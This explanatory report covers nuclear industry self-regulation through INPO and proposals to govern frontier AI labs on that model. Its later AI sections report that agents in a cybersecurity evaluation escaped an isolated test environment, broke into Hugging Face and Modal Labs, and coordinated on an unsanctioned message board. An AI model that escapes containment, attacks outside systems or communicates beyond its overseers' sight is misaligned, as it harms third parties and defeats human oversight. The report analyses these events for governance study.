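INPO defends secrecy as necessary for candour, and its own history supports this. At first it sent its evaluations to every utility, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these reports and found that the evaluators were "pulling their punches" because the chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each evaluation only to the plant's owner. Taylor and Wolak report that James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said this made discussions more open and candid. If circulation within the industry made the evaluators cautious, public release would probably have made them more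 so.

The main legal challenge came from the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader. In 1984 it asked the NRC for reports on plant incidents that INPO had shared on condition that they stayed private. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. It held that commercial information a company voluntarily gives the government counts as confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public.

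INPO and the NRC had argued that disclosure would stop people from giving frank information. The objection is that the public bears part of the risk and cannot judge a private inspector whose findings it never sees. The ruling did not keep serious incidents secret, because utilities must report them to the NRC, which publishes the reports. But people could learn more about how well a company runs its plant from INPO's analysis and ratings. The NRC partly substitutes for public scrutiny, since INPO meets with it four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. This arrangement depends on how well the NRC does its job, and at Davis-Besse the NRC had let the plant keep running.

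### Whether competition eroded safety

The utilities Rees studied hardly competed with one another, which seemed to be one reason they could share information and afford high standards. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

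To test this, Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes over the same period at those that were not. This removes national trends, including any improvement that INPO or the NRC produced equally at all plants. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold plants relative to the others. Other research found that the sales raised output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the safety gains did not come simply from running the plants less.

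Hausman acknowledged that the estimates were noisy, because such events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods and found much smaller effects on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The safest conclusion is that competition did no visible harm and that any benefit is uncertain.

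This is only partly encouraging for anyone who wants to use INPO's methods in a competitive industry. A reactor that shuts down after a mishap loses the market price of the power it would have sold, so safety is usually profitable. Chemical companies had no such reason to cut routine pollution. Hausman also warned that the result depends heavily on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that it might not hold for a plant about to close permanently.

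Taylor and Wolak also warned that spikes in electricity prices give a reactor's owner a strong motive to postpone a shutdown that safety requires. A reactor costs about $15 to run for each megawatt-hour it produces, and that electricity normally sells for $50 to $60. In Texas in the summer of 2011, the price reached $3,000. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns nearly $3 million an hour above its running costs, instead of about $40,000.

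### An INPO for offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill. The presidential commission that investigated it proposed a safety institute modelled on INPO. In *Changing Business as Usual* the commission argued that the oil companies, like the nuclear utilities, shared a reputation, had plenty of money and needed the government's permission to operate. It also thought they had room to improve. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died in American waters at more than four times the rate in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both.

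The commission may have overestimated INPO's power. It wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the NRC to shut Peach Bottom, but the order followed a tip from contractors. The commission still did not think an industry body could replace the government. Its staff said the institute would need a strong federal regulator beside it, and some commissioners thought companies might have to join before they could drill in risky areas, according to Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010).

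Petroleum News reported that the commission also saw that the oil industry was more fragmented and diverse than the nuclear industry, so INPO's design would need some rethinking. A nuclear plant has one operator, whose chief executive can answer for its rating. BP was in charge of the Deepwater Horizon's well, but Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the people on it, and Halliburton supplied the cement. An inspector would have to judge how well three companies worked together, and each might blame the others for a bad grade.

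The staff insisted that a lobbying group such as the American Petroleum Institute (API) should not run the new body. API wrote many of the industry's safety standards, but industry officials told the commission that these had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". API also campaigned against regulation, and for years it had resisted a federal rule that would have made every offshore operator adopt a full safety management system. The government announced such a rule in September 2010.

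In 2011 API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. According to Energy Tomorrow's *Center for Offshore Safety (COS)*, the Center promotes good practice and focuses on API's recommended practice for safety management systems. The federal regulator later made it the first body able to accredit the auditors operators must hire, according to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*. World Oil (2022) reported that by 2022 the Center had accredited five audit firms and its members accounted for about 75% of the industry's working hours.

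The Center resembles the later, certified version of Responsible Care more than it resembles INPO, because its auditors examine a company's management system. It has an advantage over Responsible Care because federal law requires the audits even of companies outside the Center. But it has no equivalent of NEIL, and it belongs to the lobby group that the commission's staff wanted to keep out. The oil companies shared a strong interest in avoiding another spill, but they did not create an independent inspector.

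### Reactor start-ups in 2026

The nuclear industry now faces a similar problem, because dozens of companies want to enter it and many of them have never built a reactor. Camacho reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that, in April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part but made no commitment. The other four did not reply or did not answer the question.

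The start-ups have some good reasons to wait. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, and many of the new designs are small or use different coolants. Aalo said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee commercial microreactors. Many companies still have only designs on paper, and some worry about sharing trade secrets. INPO had 11 reactor vendors in its supplier programme and confidentiality agreements with seven more, so newcomers in general have engaged with it more than the nine pilot companies have.

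On 21 July, INPO accepted TerraPower as an operating member. It was the first advanced reactor company to join as one, according to TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026). But TerraPower is in much the same position as an established utility, because it is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming with an NRC construction permit and expects to finish it in 2030. Its membership shows that INPO can attract a newcomer building a large plant, but is little evidence of whether it can attract companies with small test reactors.

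Those companies are moving quickly. UA Get Involved's *Reactor Pilot Program Hits Important Milestone* (2026) reported that two start-ups in the pilot programme had achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction by 2 July. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reported that five reactor designs had done so between June and early November. The Department of Energy authorises reactors in the programme, and Place said in January that INPO's role in it was still unclear.

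An accident at a start-up's reactor could hurt every utility, whether or not the start-up belonged to INPO. The utilities therefore have a strong reason to want start-ups to join, but little power to bring them in. A start-up also has reason to fear a public backlash, since it may have no other business. But it has to show investors progress before its money runs out, and it can free ride on the industry's good safety record. NEIL solved much of this problem for the utilities, and insurers also consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. However, pressure from insurers may come only after a company has built something.

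The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, arguing in part that the industry's own safety culture is strong. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh worked at INPO on loan from a utility before joining the commission, Nuclear News reported. The safety culture argument is reasonable for plants that INPO has inspected for decades, but not for companies it has never inspected. Aalo plans its first commercial reactors for 2028, according to Nuclear News' *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*, so the NRC and the insurers have about two years to decide what to require of a company that stays outside INPO.

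## Proposals to govern AI labs on the INPO model, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Forum shares research and advice among its members but does not inspect them. Several writers have since proposed a body more like INPO, and in 2026 some of the labs began planning a stronger body than the Forum.

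### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, bringing it to six members, and it has announced no others since. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for managing their risks, and have safety reviews that could delay or stop a release. It must also help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. These conditions should keep out the kind of laggards that joined Responsible Care, but they leave the least careful labs beyond the Forum's reach.

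By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as tests for biological risks, security for AI agents and incident reporting, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. Since March 2025 members have also had an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, which resembles INPO's circulation of operating experience. A board of members' representatives oversees the Forum, members' fees fund it, and it does no lobbying, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The absence of lobbying makes it more like INPO than like the chemical and oil industries' trade associations.

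Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. INPO also lacks the first two, but it has inspectors, ratings and the backing of the insurer NEIL, for which the Forum has no equivalent.

### Four proposals

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that scholars of domestic AI regulation often draw on government rules for nuclear safety, such as the principle that a developer must show that its risks are below a set threshold. These lessons come from the NRC's side of nuclear safety. More of the proposals discussed here depend on the example of an industry that policed itself than on Rees's theory.

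In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They make five recommendations for industry bodies, including the Forum, and two for national regulators. They think voluntary schemes can use the labs' own expertise and money to address new risks without burdening companies too much.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses Rees's theory itself. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that the labs are hostages of each other because a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. This gives each lab a reason to free ride. A second problem would remain even if every lab meant well. Suppose six labs each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one lab releases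 it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Embarrassment does little to prevent this kind of error, because the lab that makes it believes it is right. To prevent it, the labs would need to share what they know or give one another a say in release decisions.

Trout proposes requiring each of the few frontier labs to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against specific catastrophes, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. The labs could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the government would encourage the labs to form a mutual insurer like NEIL, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a more expensive pool if the labs did not. The labs would elect the mutual's board and lend it engineers, and the mutual would police them. If six labs shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay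 about $333 million for one lab's accident, so each would have a good reason to inspect the others.

Thomas is sceptical of insurance. He points out that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, and the government covers losses above that. Information about AI systems also goes out of date quickly, which makes the risk hard to price. Trout concedes the pricing problem but replies that a government agency would face it too, and that an insurer can demand particular precautions without knowing the exact risk.

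Thomas takes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model and mentions the nuclear industry's self-regulation only in passing. FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which must belong to it, and a federal agency can overrule it. Thomas proposes that Congress create a similar agency for AI and require every company above certain thresholds for measures such as computing power or revenue to join the Forum. The Forum could fine a lab that released a model without the required tests, or suspend the model. Small changes to the tests would take effect at once unless the agency stepped in.

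In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body with federal oversight. Its reviews of models before release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that from its first day could block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

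Hassabis's idea advanced quickly, but without the federal oversight. Li (2026) reported in the Chinese-language Wallstreetcn that a draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September the three were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with no government oversight. It would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release, and certify auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that its enforcement powers were still undefined.

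### Shared reputation after the Hugging Face break-in

The best test so far of whether the labs share a reputation came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own tests.

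A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of rival labs published a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. OpenAI then disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

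But on 16 November, California sued OpenAI alone over the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). More than 30 other companies joined a security alliance led by Nvidia that did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Uko, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026).

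The lawsuit is the more direct evidence about shared reputation. The employees' statement shows that people at rival labs worry about the same dangers, but it was largely about AI systems that design their own successors. Many might have signed it without the break-in. Rees's theory depends on outsiders punishing every firm for one firm's accident. If courts and customers can tell OpenAI from Anthropic, a rival may even gain from OpenAI's trouble. A worse accident could still hurt every lab. Trout points to Fukushima, after which Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, regardless of who owned them.

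There is also some evidence that what one lab builds can affect how the government treats another, even before an accident. Nolan reported that in the summer of 2026 the government delayed the full release of an OpenAI model because it had capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models.

### A small but unsettled membership

The labs are few enough to watch one another closely. Thomas expects a compulsory body to have perhaps a dozen members, and argues that a fraud like Bernie Madoff's, which FINRA missed among thousands of brokers, would be harder to hide in a group that small. Chief executives in a small group can also put pressure on each other more easily, as nuclear utility executives did at INPO's annual meetings.

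But it is unclear who belongs in the group. Elon Musk's xAI was the only major American lab outside the Forum in April 2026, according to Thomas. Li reported that the planned Standards Authority did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models at first, though it might if their models became capable enough. Chinese developers are also close behind the American labs, and anyone can download many of their models. In the nuclear industry, utilities could see who was building a reactor in the United States, and a foreign utility could not quickly sell them a copy of its own.

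Widening the membership would reduce this problem, but peer pressure is harder to apply across many countries, as WANO's experience suggests.

### Rivalry and antitrust law

Trout expects competition to discourage frequent errors, such as invented facts, because unreliable models lose customers. But a lab that delays a model to study the risk of a rare catastrophe mostly helps its competitors, whereas a reactor's owner usually profits from safety.

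In the ten-firm example, a firm that took care ended up 2 worse off. If care also delays a lab's product and costs it *r* in sales to faster rivals, its loss is 2 + *r*. The association must then make the chance of catching an offender times the penalty, *p* × *S*, larger than that loss. If *r* is 10 and the association catches half the offenders, the penalty must exceed 24, compared with 4 without rivalry. If every lab has to wait equally long, most of *r* disappears.

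The best argument for compulsory rules is that competition pushes labs to weaken voluntary safety measures, and the labs' behaviour supports it. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in a unilateral promise "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut its testing time. FINRA's members also compete fiercely, but a firm that leaves to avoid its rules can no longer trade securities.

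An agreement between rivals to slow development can also look like a cartel. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

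Both may be right about different kinds of cooperation. Sharing a test method keeps nothing from customers, so it is probably easier to defend than a joint delay. A waiver would protect more ambitious agreements, but it could hide an ordinary attempt to limit competition. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators. Thomas proposes a statute, since Congress's rules for FINRA let that body coordinate rivals without antitrust liability, a protection the planned Standards Authority lacks.

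### Disagreement over what to measure

INPO's inspectors judged plants that used similar technology and had been running for years. AI labs have much less experience to draw on, but they have begun to agree on some practices. The Forum has published advice on safety tests since 2023, and its members must accept outside evaluation as part of safety research. Trout still describes the industry's standards as in flux.

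On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the score.

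Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that a perplexity limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and that labs could then build more capable models without crossing the limit.

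Kaplan objects to the choice of measure, so the exchange is a hopeful sign for cooperation. But perplexity would measure only how powerful a model is. INPO also needed to know whether people ran their plants well, and the labs would need a comparable standard for conduct, covering, for example, how carefully staff isolate a model during a dangerous test.

### Inspectors and access

METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the Hugging Face attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that inspectors of AI labs may have an advantage over INPO. Computers can record what agents do between visits, whereas INPO's teams at Peach Bottom had to rely on what crews let them see.

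METR investigated only after the attack, however, and an inspector needs access beforehand. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release only when a lab agrees. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that labs can stop cooperating at any time, and that the institute can neither compel disclosure nor block a release. The institute has also reported that some model capabilities exceed its evaluators' expertise.

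The people best able to inspect a lab often work for its competitors. INPO could borrow another utility's operators without giving that utility much commercial advantage, but an engineer inspecting a rival lab might learn very valuable training methods. Independent auditors, which the Standards Authority plans to certify, would reduce this risk. But they would lack part of what made INPO's visits effective, since a chief executive may care more about a respected competitor's opinion than a hired auditor's.

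### The regulator behind the peers

Peach Bottom's owner changed course only after the NRC had closed the plant. No American agency has a settled power to shut down an AI lab, though the federal government showed that it could stop a product in 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. But Nolan described the government's interventions as having few rules and little transparency. A lab that met its peers' standards could not be confident that officials would leave it alone, or that they would act against a lab that ignored those standards.

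State laws provide a more predictable but weaker backstop. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, under 0.2% of annual revenue for any company it covers, so the fine adds little to *S*.

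Illinois may do more to raise *p*, the chance of catching a careless lab. Its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Labs cannot avoid these audits by staying out of an industry body. But the audits could be as ineffective as Responsible Care's if auditors only check that a lab has followed its own plan.

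### Capture and harm to outsiders

Critics fear that the largest labs will write rules that suit themselves. Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. This argument is persuasive for frontier companies, but less so for small developers of open models if the rules later extend to them.

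Thomas also argues that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a supervised body would at least move the argument into a public process, with independent directors and a government veto. The Standards Authority, as planned in September, would have no government veto. According to Li, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry without necessarily solving the problem. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. In a study of lab security, RAND questioned whether voluntary commitments could withstand competition. RAND also warned that overly strict government requirements could shut out small firms, so government control does not remove the danger to new entrants.

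Much of the harm from a lab's mistake may fall on people who have no say in any such body. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Labs may neglect harm to outsiders, much as Responsible Care's members neglected routine pollution. Liability can make a lab pay some of the cost, and Trout's compulsory insurance would make it pay part of that in advance. But Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, and a lab cannot pay more in damages than it owns. For larger harms, Thomas argues that regulators must be able to stop a model before its release, because a court may be unable to repair the damage afterwards.
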